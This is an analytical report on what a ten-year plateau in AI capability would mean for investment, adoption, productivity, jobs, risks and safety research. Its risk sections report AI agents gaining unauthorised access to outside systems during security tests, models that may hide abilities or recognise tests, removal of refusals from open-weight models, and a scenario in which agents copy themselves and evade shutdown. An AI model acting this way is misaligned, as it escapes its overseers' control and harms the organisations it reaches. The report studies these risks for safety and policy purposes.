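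For now, customer demand is giving investors reason to continue. In 2025 the leading AI developers' revenue was tripling every year. In November 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that its business with companies had doubled in the third quarter, EconoTimes reports. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) also found strong demand for AI in the latest results of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon. If AI revenue keeps tripling every year while capital spending grows by 84% a year, revenue will gradually catch up. If revenue grows more slowly than spending, the gap will widen and investors may lose patience.

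The world's existing AI chips would remain in use if that happened. When the stock of computing power grows 2.3-fold in a year, chips bought that year make up 57% of it. If companies then halved their yearly purchases, the stock would still grow by 28% in the first year and 22% in the second, ignoring chips that wear out. But companies would probably use more of their computing power to serve paying customers and less for training and experiments. New models would then improve less, giving customers little reason to spend more and investors little reason to return.

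Long lead times could make the damage last. If a chipmaker cancelled a new factory in 2028 and started again in 2031, the factory would not open until 2035 or 2036. Three years of lost confidence could therefore delay new capacity by much more than three years, even if AI had not reached a technical limit.

Even so, a crash would more likely cause a slowdown than a strict plateau. Bankrupt companies would have to sell their chips cheaply, and the surviving developers and universities could use them to test new methods. Researchers could also still use existing AI models in their work. Capabilities would stay flat for ten years only if all of this research produced almost nothing.

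## What adoption and productivity data show

Investors will keep funding AI only if customers gain enough from it. So far, the American economy seems to be absorbing AI as a useful tool. About half of workers use it at least occasionally, few use it every day, and economists struggle to find its effect on productivity. These figures are poor evidence of whether AI itself is levelling off, because they could look the same while models improved quickly, and most would probably keep rising for years after models stopped improving.

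### How many firms and workers use AI

The Census Bureau regularly asks American businesses whether they have used AI in any business function in the last two weeks (NC Department of Commerce, *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*). Between December 2025 and early May 2026, 17% to 20% said yes (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) puts the share at about a quarter in the figures available in December.

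Census figures from before November 2025 are not comparable with later ones, because the Bureau had asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that used a chatbot to write job adverts could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. Reported adoption rose from about 9% in mid-2025 under the old question to about 18% at the end of the year under the new one, so some of that doubling came from the wording. But adoption was also growing quickly before the change. Allen (2026) calculates in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that it rose by 68% in the year to September 2025.

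Gallup asks employees how often they use AI in their jobs and gets much higher numbers. The table combines its latest results with those in Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* and *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*.

| Employees who use AI at work | August 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few times a year or more | 45% | 50% | 53% |
| A few times a week or more | 23% | 28% | 32% |
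| Daily | 10% | 13% | 16% |

Daily AI use grew by 60% in a year, while the share of employees who use AI at all grew by less than 20%. A survey that records only whether people use AI would miss most of this change.

The Census and Gallup figures differ partly because one counts firms and the other counts people. Most firms are small, and small firms use AI less. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, so firms using AI had on average about twice as many employees as firms that didn't. Allen reports that 41% of individuals were using generative AI for work at about the same time. Some of them presumably used it without their employer knowing, or in ways that the person answering the survey for the firm didn't think worth counting.

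The amount of time people spend using AI matters more for output than the number of people who use it. Most surveys count someone who asks a chatbot one question a week as a user, though that use adds almost nothing to the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites an estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. That estimate is old, and daily use at work has about doubled since the spring of 2025.

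### Why productivity figures show so little

If workers use AI for a share *s* of all working hours and produce a fraction *e* more in those hours, total output per hour rises by about

$$g=s\,e$$

The same estimate puts the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI makes an hour of work about 25% more productive. That would be a large benefit for the people using it. But a gain of under one point, spread over several years, is hard to see in an economy whose productivity normally rises by about 2% a year. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1% higher than a year before, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years.

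Output per hour can also rise without better technology, for example when firms buy more equipment for each worker or run their existing staff and machines harder. Economists subtract these effects from growth in output per hour to get growth in utilization-adjusted total factor productivity. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that this measure grew by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%. This undermines the claim that recent productivity growth proves AI is already transforming the economy, though a single year of this measure is noisy and doesn't show that AI has had no effect.

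Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly find, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that AI's effect on total productivity has been small and that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. They note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They still expect large effects later, partly because firms and workers are learning to use the tools better.

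### The productivity J-curve

Adopting a new technology can lower measured productivity before raising it. A firm that starts using AI may have to reorganise its records, retrain its staff and decide who checks the results. This takes working time but produces nothing the firm can sell, so output per hour falls at first. It rises later, when the extra work ends and the new way of working increases output. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve, because a graph of it dips and then climbs.

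In a hypothetical example, a firm has 100 employees who each normally make one unit a day. Some of them stop production work for a time to redesign how the firm operates.

| Year | Employees working on the redesign | Daily output of each other employee | Total daily output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 90 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.05 | 94.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.15 | 109 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.20 | 120 |

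A statistician who looked at this firm in year 1 would conclude that AI had made it 10% less productive. Even if AI stopped improving that year, the firm's output would grow by a third over the next three years.

Gallup's results fit an early point on this curve. In May 2026, 65% of employees in organisations that had introduced AI said it had helped their productivity, and 17% called the effect extremely positive. But Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* finds that the benefits seem to come in individual tasks rather than in wider workplace systems. Factory owners were at a similar stage when they used electric motors to turn their old shafts.

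These results also fit a tool that will never do more than help with individual tasks. The J-curve can explain away almost any disappointing figure unless it comes with a testable prediction, such as that firms which reorganised early will pull ahead of similar firms that did not. If they have not done so by about 2029, the J-curve will be a poor explanation of AI's small effect.

### What the data-centre boom adds to output

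AI also raises GDP through spending on data centres, which counts whether or not anyone benefits from the models. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, companies' spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumes that companies import three-quarters of what they buy, and imports add nothing to American output, so this spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The figure rises to about 0.6% when it includes the effect of higher share prices, which came with the boom and encourage people to spend more.

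Furman's earlier calculation seemed to show a much larger effect. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reported it as showing that growth in early 2025 came almost entirely from technology investment. That calculation subtracted the investment from growth and held everything else constant. The new estimate also accounts for imports and for the higher interest rates caused by the boom, which hold back housing and other investment. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) likewise find that AI investment contributed less to growth in 2025 than the raw spending suggests, because so much of the equipment was imported.

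None of these figures measures how useful AI is. Furman leaves out any productivity gains from using it, and describes the signs of such gains as "debatable and not large". If construction stopped and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth in the model would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. GDP growth could therefore slow while firms were getting more out of the AI they already had, which matters for anyone hoping to detect an AI plateau from GDP data.

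### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest sign that AI may be changing the economy is in the hiring of young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) studied payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranked occupations by how far language models could do or speed up their tasks, and compared the most exposed two-fifths with the rest.

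Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in jobs more exposed to AI has fallen by about 11% since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while employment in less exposed jobs has risen by about 10%. Employment in the more exposed jobs is therefore 19% below where it would be had it kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of widespread job losses. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more. The declines are largest in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them.

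Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, it is smaller in national surveys, and the two groups of occupations had already diverged somewhat around the pandemic. In a 2026 paper from the think tank EIG, Iscenko and Curto Millet argued that AI was not the most plausible explanation for the findings in an earlier version of the study. One rival explanation is that higher interest rates hit the same occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, which reasonably answers the interest-rate explanation but doesn't rule out every other cause.

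Studies from France and Sweden find some of the same pattern. *Generative AI*, an October study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. But fewer people were also leaving their jobs, and firms that used AI intensively had about the same growth in total staff as other firms. In Sweden, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations fell by 6.5% relative to less exposed ones at the same employer, according to AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people*. The researchers there attributed the general fall in job adverts mainly to a weak economy.

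Canadian researchers disagree about AI's effect on employment. In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) used Statistics Canada's monthly survey of workers up to December 2025. Employment among people aged 15 to 29 had grown by about 5% since ChatGPT's release, half the rate for those aged 30 to 49, but exposure to AI made no significant difference in either group. The number of coders under 30, however, stagnated. A newer Statistics Canada study again found little evidence that AI had caused weak youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. But the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people were having more trouble finding work in exposed occupations. The Logic reports that the gap in job-finding rates between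 the most and least exposed workers grew from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 in 2025.

Part of this disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. The Bank of Canada and the French researchers looked at hiring, where a change appears first, while Mehdi and Frenette looked mainly at total employment. If a firm that replaces 15% of its staff each year cuts hiring by a fifth, its total staff shrinks by only 3% in a year, and by less if fewer people leave. Mehdi and Frenette's youngest group also includes teenagers, and the jobs they count as exposed to AI include retail sales, so they could easily miss an effect limited to new graduates in office jobs.

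AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring somewhat, though nobody has measured the effect reliably. Even a large effect would be little evidence for or against a plateau. Brynjolfsson and colleagues rank jobs by their exposure to AI, mainly using ratings published in 2024, and the gap in entry-level employment between more and less exposed jobs could keep widening just because more firms started using the abilities AI had then.

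### Three explanations for slow adoption

Slow adoption would be evidence for a plateau if firms held back mainly because AI could not do their work. But they may need time to reorganise, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, or find that AI can do the work but not reliably enough.

Radiology shows how far adoption can lag behind ability. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better than them within five years. Yet forecasts now show the profession growing for decades. In slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan writes that this does not seem to be because radiologists outperform AI at any identified ability, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. If so, the number of radiologists is almost no evidence of how well AI reads scans.

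The three explanations predict different things for 2027 to 2029.

| What to watch | AI has reached a ceiling | Firms need time to reorganise | Products are unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | Keeps rising at first, then levels off below full adoption | Keeps rising, with slow industries following fast ones | Rises, but many firms try AI and drop it |
| Gains at firms that adopted early | Rise as they reorganise, then stop | Keep growing as they reorganise and switch to newer models | Stay small, because checking the results uses up the time saved |
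| Response to a new model | Little change in what customers use AI for | New uses appear first at firms that have already reorganised | Use jumps when errors become rarer, even if the hardest tasks stay out of reach |
| Tests of the best models | No progress on unsolved tasks | Continued progress | Scores rise faster than consistency |

The first row will be the easiest to observe but the least useful for telling the explanations apart, because all three columns start with rising adoption. As of the end of 2026, the last row is evidence against a ceiling for checkable tasks, and the trials of freelance and office work suggest that unreliability is an obstacle. More than one explanation can be true at once, so a hospital or a bank could face two obstacles and would adopt AI slowly even if one were removed.

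### Why economic data would reveal a plateau late

Adoption could rise for years after AI stopped improving, because most firms have yet to use what already exists. The Census figures allow a rough illustration. Suppose the share of firms using AI, *a*, follows a logistic curve towards a ceiling *L*. Then the ratio

$$\frac{a}{L-a}$$

grows by the same factor every year. The table takes the rise from 18% to 25% over the past year and continues it in two ways. In the first, better models eventually make AI worthwhile for every firm. In the second, AI stops improving now and is only ever worthwhile for 60% of them, a number chosen for the example.

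| Share of firms using AI in December | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI keeps improving (ceiling of 100%) | 25% | 34% | 43% | 54% | 73% |
| AI stops improving now (ceiling of 60%) | 25% | 33% | 40% | 46% | 54% |

The two paths differ by one percentage point after a year, while the Census figure varied within a three-point range in under five months. The paths might be clearly distinguishable by 2029, but only to someone who already knew what to expect from the first. Adoption more than doubles by 2031 on both paths. Repeated tests of the models themselves would probably show within a year if they had stopped improving entirely.

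A plateau might speed up adoption for a while. A manager who expects a much better model next year has a reason to put off an expensive reorganisation, since the firm might have to do it again. That reason would disappear once models stopped improving. Software companies could also build products without worrying that the next model would make them obsolete. Adoption could then rise because progress had stopped, but nobody could tell this from the adoption figures.

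The first economic signs of a plateau would appear in industries that adopted AI early. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms already use AI, according to the same Fortune article, so they have less catching up to do than other firms. If their productivity gains faded while the models' test scores also stopped improving, a plateau would be a likely explanation. If only the productivity gains faded, the firms might have run out of easy uses for AI.

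### What today's AI could still add to growth

The estimated gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points reflects the small amount of AI use at the time. Wider use would increase the gain even if AI never improved again. If people used AI for 3.5% of working hours at the start of a plateau and 25% ten years later, the total gain would depend on how much AI helped in the added hours.

| Extra output in each added hour of AI use | Extra output in the whole economy after ten years | Addition to yearly growth |
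|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2% | 0.2 percentage points |
| 25% | 5.4% | 0.5 percentage points |
| 50% | 10.8% | 1.0 percentage point |

The middle row assumes that the 25% gain implied by the estimate also applies to the added hours. That figure may be too high, because people probably start with the tasks where AI helps most, or too low, because the estimate comes from a time when most people used AI as a chatbot. Today's agents can work for hours without supervision, and those hours don't appear in counts of the time people spend using AI. Firms that reorganise around agents could gain much more than firms that only give their staff a chatbot.

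Even in the middle row, American productivity growth would rise by about a quarter, enough for economists to notice and for many people to believe that AI was still advancing. Carollo and colleagues describe a general-purpose technology as one that spreads widely, leads to further inventions and keeps improving, and they think AI meets all three conditions. During a strict plateau, it would no longer meet the third. Once firms had finished adopting and reorganising around the existing models, AI's contribution to growth would fade unless people kept inventing new uses for them.

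## Which risks remain if the best systems stop improving

Firms, criminals, armies and police forces would keep adopting AI for years after it stopped improving. A plateau would postpone the dangers that require more capable systems than today's. People could still misuse existing systems, and the harm could grow as more people gain access.

### Why a plateau could be safer

The gravest warnings about AI concern systems that nobody has built yet. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's researchers expect an AI that substantially surpasses people in every field to pursue the wrong goals, and they think building one with anything like today's methods would probably lead to human extinction. They also argue that nothing stops AI at the human level, so they would see a plateau as only a delay,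 but the systems they fear would not exist while it lasted.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about later ones. If evhub is right, a world that kept its current models for ten years would avoid much of the danger.

Researchers would also have time to study the models. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put confident limits on the risk even a few months ahead. Looking ahead would matter less if the next model could do no more than the last one. Defences would stay useful for longer. A bank that had tested its systems against the best available AI could expect the result to still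 hold a year later.

METR's October review of Anthropic gives this case some support. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered the company's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim is correct, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto it, though it removed nothing.

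That conclusion depends mostly on the models' limited capabilities, which a plateau would preserve. But it would hold them at their level at the end of 2026, and models have improved since July. The review also covers only harm from the models' own misalignment, not harm from people who misuse them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists four weaknesses in its own argument about misalignment. The models might have stronger hidden abilities, or recognise tests more often, than the company believes. They might misbehave only in circumstances that are hard to find. Their abilities and inclinations might also change suddenly as they are scaled up. A plateau would largely remove the last worry, but the other three apply to models that already exist.

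### How a fixed capability gets cheaper

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes two effects of better algorithms. The access effect lets more people afford a model of a given ability. The performance effect lets everyone train a better model with the same compute. Both now operate, so by the time a small group can afford a model with a dangerous ability, the largest developers have a stronger one that defenders can use. In a strict plateau, the largest developers' models stop improving while everyone else continues to catch up.

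If the compute needed for a given capability halves every *h* months, then after *t* months it has fallen by a factor of

$$2^{t/h}$$

If the compute needed to train a given model halves every eight months, it will fall by a factor of 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, in ten years. A model that costs $1 billion to train today would then cost about $30,000, even if chips became no cheaper.

The eight-month figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which gives a median of 8.4 months and a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That uncertainty grows very large over ten years. The last row of the table uses a slower rate for comparison.

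| Compute halves every | Reduction after ten years | Cost of a training run that costs $1 billion today |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 107 million-fold | About $9 |
| 8 months | 33,000-fold | $30,000 |
| 14.3 months | 340-fold | $3 million |
| 24 months | 32-fold | $31 million |

The $9 training cost for a frontier model in the first row is unrealistic and mainly shows the danger of extrapolating this far. Researchers also disagree about whether the eight-month estimate was right for its own period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single capability scale and finds efficiency gains higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Whitfill that such estimates are biased because measured efficiency is correlated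 with the size of training runs. Correcting for this might reduce the estimated gain by a factor of about ten.

Even if the estimate is right about the past, the rate might not hold during a plateau. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual innovations from a small model and measured how much more compute it needed. The innovations they tested explained less than a tenfold gain, and they estimate that the others in the literature account for less than another tenfold gain.

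They argue that most of the missing gain came from methods that help more as compute grows. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM, an older network design, to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. A group that tried to copy a frontier model with ever less compute would be moving towards the scale at which new methods have helped least. However, the largest transformers in these scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters, so applying the results to frontier models requires a long extrapolation.

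If the plateau came about because researchers had run out of ideas or money, efficiency would probably stop improving too. The 33,000-fold reduction fits a plateau in which researchers keep finding more efficient algorithms, but the leaders can no longer use the savings to build better models.

### Open weights and removable safeguards

Most people who want a capable model will never have to train one, because they can download an open-weight model. Estimates of how far these lag behind the best closed models vary:

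- Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026 on its index of many benchmarks.
- *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4–6 months on those with public questions but 8–10 months on those with private ones.
- Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the lag at 6 to 18 months throughout the history of these models.

The difference between public and private benchmarks suggests that open-weight models may be weaker than their best-known scores imply, perhaps because developers train with the public tests in mind. Even so, if the best closed models stopped improving and open-weight models kept improving at the same pace, the open-weight models would catch up within about 18 months on the longest of these estimates. Their progress might slow, however, because a company that could no longer attract investors would have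 less reason to give its models away.

When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can screen requests, close accounts and fix a safeguard that fails. It loses this control once people download the model. They can run it without any outside filter, and with some extra training they can stop it from refusing harmful requests. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which the British government's science office, GO-Science, wrote for policymakers, describes open systems as easier for outsiders to examine but harder to monitor.

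Nobody can recall the copies of a leaked or stolen model. Today such a model falls behind the best systems within a year or so, but in a plateau it would stay close to them for as long as the plateau lasted.

### Cyberattacks

Open-weight models can already turn known software flaws into attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October experiment with the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in its code before users receive the update. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. A plateau would not close the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it, and such attacks would probably become cheaper.

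AI models can also find software flaws faster than people can fix them. One model can search many programs at once, but the maintainers of each program have to confirm every report, make a repair that breaks nothing else and get it to users. If a backlog builds up, an attacker with a similar model could find the same flaws before they are fixed. However, attackers exploit only a small share of recorded flaws, so a large backlog is less dangerous than it might seem.

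A plateau could help defenders most in cybersecurity. A model of fixed ability can find only so many flaws in existing software, and every repair reduces the number left for attackers. If models keep improving, each new one may find flaws that the last one missed. But repairs could take a long time. If maintainers had a backlog of 5,000 flaws, for example, and fixed 100 a month while new code added 50, clearing it would take more than eight years. AI can write many fixes, but someone still has to check them, and hospitals and factories often run old machines that nobody updates. The risk might therefore rise for several years before it fell.

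### Biological weapons

The evidence about biological weapons is harder to judge, because companies keep much of it private. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials", which test how much AI helps people with tasks relevant to making a weapon. Amodei also said that Anthropic had blocked potential attempts to use its models for bioweapons. He was defending the company's safety record against a critic, so his account is not neutral.

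The safeguards on closed models can fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic could fix the gap once it found it, but nobody can fix such a gap in a model that people run on their own computers.

Cheaper AI would not supply an attacker with materials, equipment or practical laboratory skill. If these are the main obstacles, wider access to today's models would add little danger. If the main obstacle is missing knowledge that today's models can supply, more people would get that help every year during a plateau. Defenders would also find it harder to catch up than in cybersecurity. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, while a new vaccine needs trials, factories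 and people willing to take it.

### How tools become agents

People sometimes expect a plateau to be safe because it would leave us with tools. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the institute that later became MIRI for neglecting what he called tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which works out a route and shows it to the driver but does not drive the car. A very capable AI could work in the same way, with people deciding whether to follow its advice.

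Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that such tools would lose out to agents. An agent is faster and cheaper because it can act without waiting for a person. It can also think better because it can choose what to look up, which experiments to run and how long to work on a problem. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed an alternative in which many specialised AI services, each doing a limited task, could together do almost anything without any single agent pursuing long-term goals of its own.

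Branwen's economic argument has held up well. Companies began to sell agents as soon as language models were good enough to make them useful. Drexler was partly right too, since most agents still work on tasks that people set.

Developers can turn a tool into an agent without improving the model. A simple program can carry out instructions in the model's text, such as running a search or editing a file, then give the model the results and repeat until the task is finished. The surrounding software can also greatly affect what the model achieves, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

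In several incidents in 2026, agents took serious actions outside the limits of their task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during security tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. They were also running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is normal in such tests.

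Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts. It did not find the fourth, from January, until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. According to a critic whom Mowshowitz cites, the company told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later walked this back.

The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic's assessment does not cover. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) discussed one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, as well as patterns across the industry.

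Such incidents could become more common even if models never changed, because agents could be run more often. If one run in a million causes serious damage, increasing use from a million runs a day to a hundred million would raise the number of serious incidents from about one a day to about a hundred. The damage also depends on what the agent can access. During a plateau, developers could make a familiar model more reliable, but firms might respond by giving it more access.

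### Dependence, concentrated power and surveillance

People can also come to rely on AI even if it never improves. In one GO-Science scenario, many young people depend on AI companions for friendship, therapy and romance, which leaves them less motivated to form human relationships. In another, many workers cannot do their jobs when AI systems fail. A firm that has stopped training junior staff might find it hard to return to its old way of working. If thousands of firms use the same model, one fault could affect them all at once.

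A plateau would probably weaken the leading AI companies, since competitors could catch up and prices would fall. But power would not necessarily be spread more evenly, because a country that supplied most of the world's cheap models and data centres could gain influence over the countries that depended on them.

Even if AI stopped improving, governments could use it to watch their citizens more closely. Recording calls and messages is already easy, but until recently someone had to listen to or read them. Current models can transcribe and summarise them, so the main limits are cost, access to the data and the law. A plateau would not change access or the law, and the cost would continue to fall.

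### What separates the two British scenarios

GO-Science published its five scenarios for 2030 in June 2026. In two of them, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", AI progress slows after 2028. The scenarios are not predictions, and they leave out any new action by the British government. GO-Science scores each scenario on scales from 1 to 5, where a higher security score means AI is safer.

| | Slow Burn | Open Frontier |
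|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 |
| Distribution and access to models | 3 | 5 |
| Security | 4 | 2 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 3 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 |

Systems with a capability score of 1 are still substantially more capable than those of mid-2026, so neither scenario is a strict plateau that starts now. But AI's abilities are almost identical in the two scenarios. It writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity, but it struggles with open-ended work and occasionally needs people to intervene. The large difference in security must therefore come from something other than capability.

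Cyberattacks are frequent in both scenarios. In Slow Burn, AI also helps people find and fix flaws, and new software contains far fewer of them, so defenders generally keep up. In Open Frontier, attackers usually stay ahead, with AI running campaigns that last for weeks. GO-Science assumes these outcomes rather than deriving them from a model, but they are plausible because Open Frontier has more capable models that anyone can modify, and greater hostility between the American and Chinese blocs.

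Agents cause little serious damage in Slow Burn. They sometimes delete emails or fall under an attacker's control, but organisations limit their access because of legal, social and safety concerns. In Open Frontier, businesses often give agents a great deal of access and autonomy. Operators occasionally lose control of them, and some of these agents gather resources, make many copies of themselves and evade shutdown. The agents are about equally capable in both futures, so the difference is probably due mainly to the access people give them.

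Slow Burn is less attractive than its security score suggests. Part of its safety comes from people using AI cautiously, and the economy gains very little from AI. Open Frontier has more accidents and attacks but considerably higher productivity. Slow Burn also has harms despite its security score, including fake media that damage trust in elections.

More safety research cannot explain the difference, because investors cut funding for it in both scenarios. Open-weight models alone cannot explain it either, since they narrow the gap with closed models in both, though by more in Open Frontier. GO-Science changes several conditions at once, so we cannot tell from its scenarios how much each contributes. The descriptions suggest that the speed of repairs matters most for cyberattacks, and the access people give to agents for accidents. People could still change both after a plateau begins, but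 they could not take back models that others had already downloaded.

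## How a ten-year plateau would change safety research

AI models often go out of date before safety researchers have finished studying them. During a plateau, researchers could study the same systems for years, but the AI that ended the plateau might work quite differently. How much a project would gain from ten extra years depends on how long it takes to produce useful results and on whether those results would apply to the new kind of AI. The table gives rough estimates of both.

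| Kind of work | Time to pay off | Value in a ten-year plateau | Use after a change of paradigm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of deployed systems | Months to 3 years | Much higher | Low for fixes to one model, higher for general safety engineering |
| Evaluation methods | Months for a test, about 5 years to check that it predicts accidents | Higher | Partial |
| Interpretability | 3–10 years | Higher | Partial, since ideas carry over better than finished tools |
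| Theory meant to hold for any advanced AI | 10 years or more | Much higher | High, if the theory succeeds |
| Training new researchers | 3–6 years | Much higher | High, if they can change subject |
| Emergency measures for imminent AGI | Weeks to 2 years | Lower | Low, except for security and access controls |

### Reliability and testing

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), leaves out ordinary mistakes, in which an AI causes harm without knowing that it will. Shah and colleagues expect standard safety engineering to make catastrophic mistakes much rarer than catastrophic misuse or misalignment. They recommend releasing systems in stages, keeping AI away from the most dangerous decisions, and using "shields", software that checks an action before the AI carries it out. This work would matter more in a plateau,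 because firms would give familiar models more tasks and more access.

It would also be easier to do well. Suppose an agent fails seriously with probability *p* on each run, and that failures are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If serious failures occur independently with probability *p* per run, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. To show with 95% confidence that they happen less than once in a million runs, a firm therefore needs about three million runs without one. At 10,000 runs a day, that takes 300 days. Today the firm would probably switch to a newer model before then and have to start again. A clean record would still be weak evidence about attackers, who look for failures on purpose, or about circumstances that did not come up in those runs.

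Evaluators could also find out whether their tests work. A safety test is useful if models that do badly on it later cause more accidents, but evaluators rarely have time to collect enough accident reports on one generation of models before the next replaces it. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) criticises tests that question a language model about its behaviour, because an agent built on the same model may act differently. The paper argues that current alignment training has a similar weakness, since it concentrates on short interactions and does little to prevent bad behaviour in long ones. It is unclear how much agents' behaviour differs from the models' answers, and a plateau would give researchers time to measure this.

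### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to find out how a model computes its answers. One common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity inside a model as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Researchers can often tell what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it. But they usually have to train new autoencoders for each new model, so every release makes some of their work obsolete.

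A detailed map of one model would be much more useful if people used that model for ten years. Researchers could look for hidden abilities, or for signs that the model recognises tests. Anthropic lists both as weaknesses in its own safety argument. If open-weight models caught up with the best closed ones, universities could do this work without a company's permission. But companies would still release cheaper models during a plateau, so researchers would gain most by agreeing on a few to study closely.

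### Theory and new researchers

Shah and colleagues chose safeguards that developers could add to current models at short notice. They recognised that theory might offer stronger and more general guarantees, but they thought AGI by 2030 was plausible and doubted the theory would be ready. A ten-year plateau would make that reason for neglecting theory much weaker.

Theoretical research is also less tied to one kind of AI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that true paradigm shifts are nearly impossible to predict, but that researchers can still work on principles that hold for any superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. According to the paper, such shifts can be expected when developers reach the limits of current methods, so a plateau would make one more likely.

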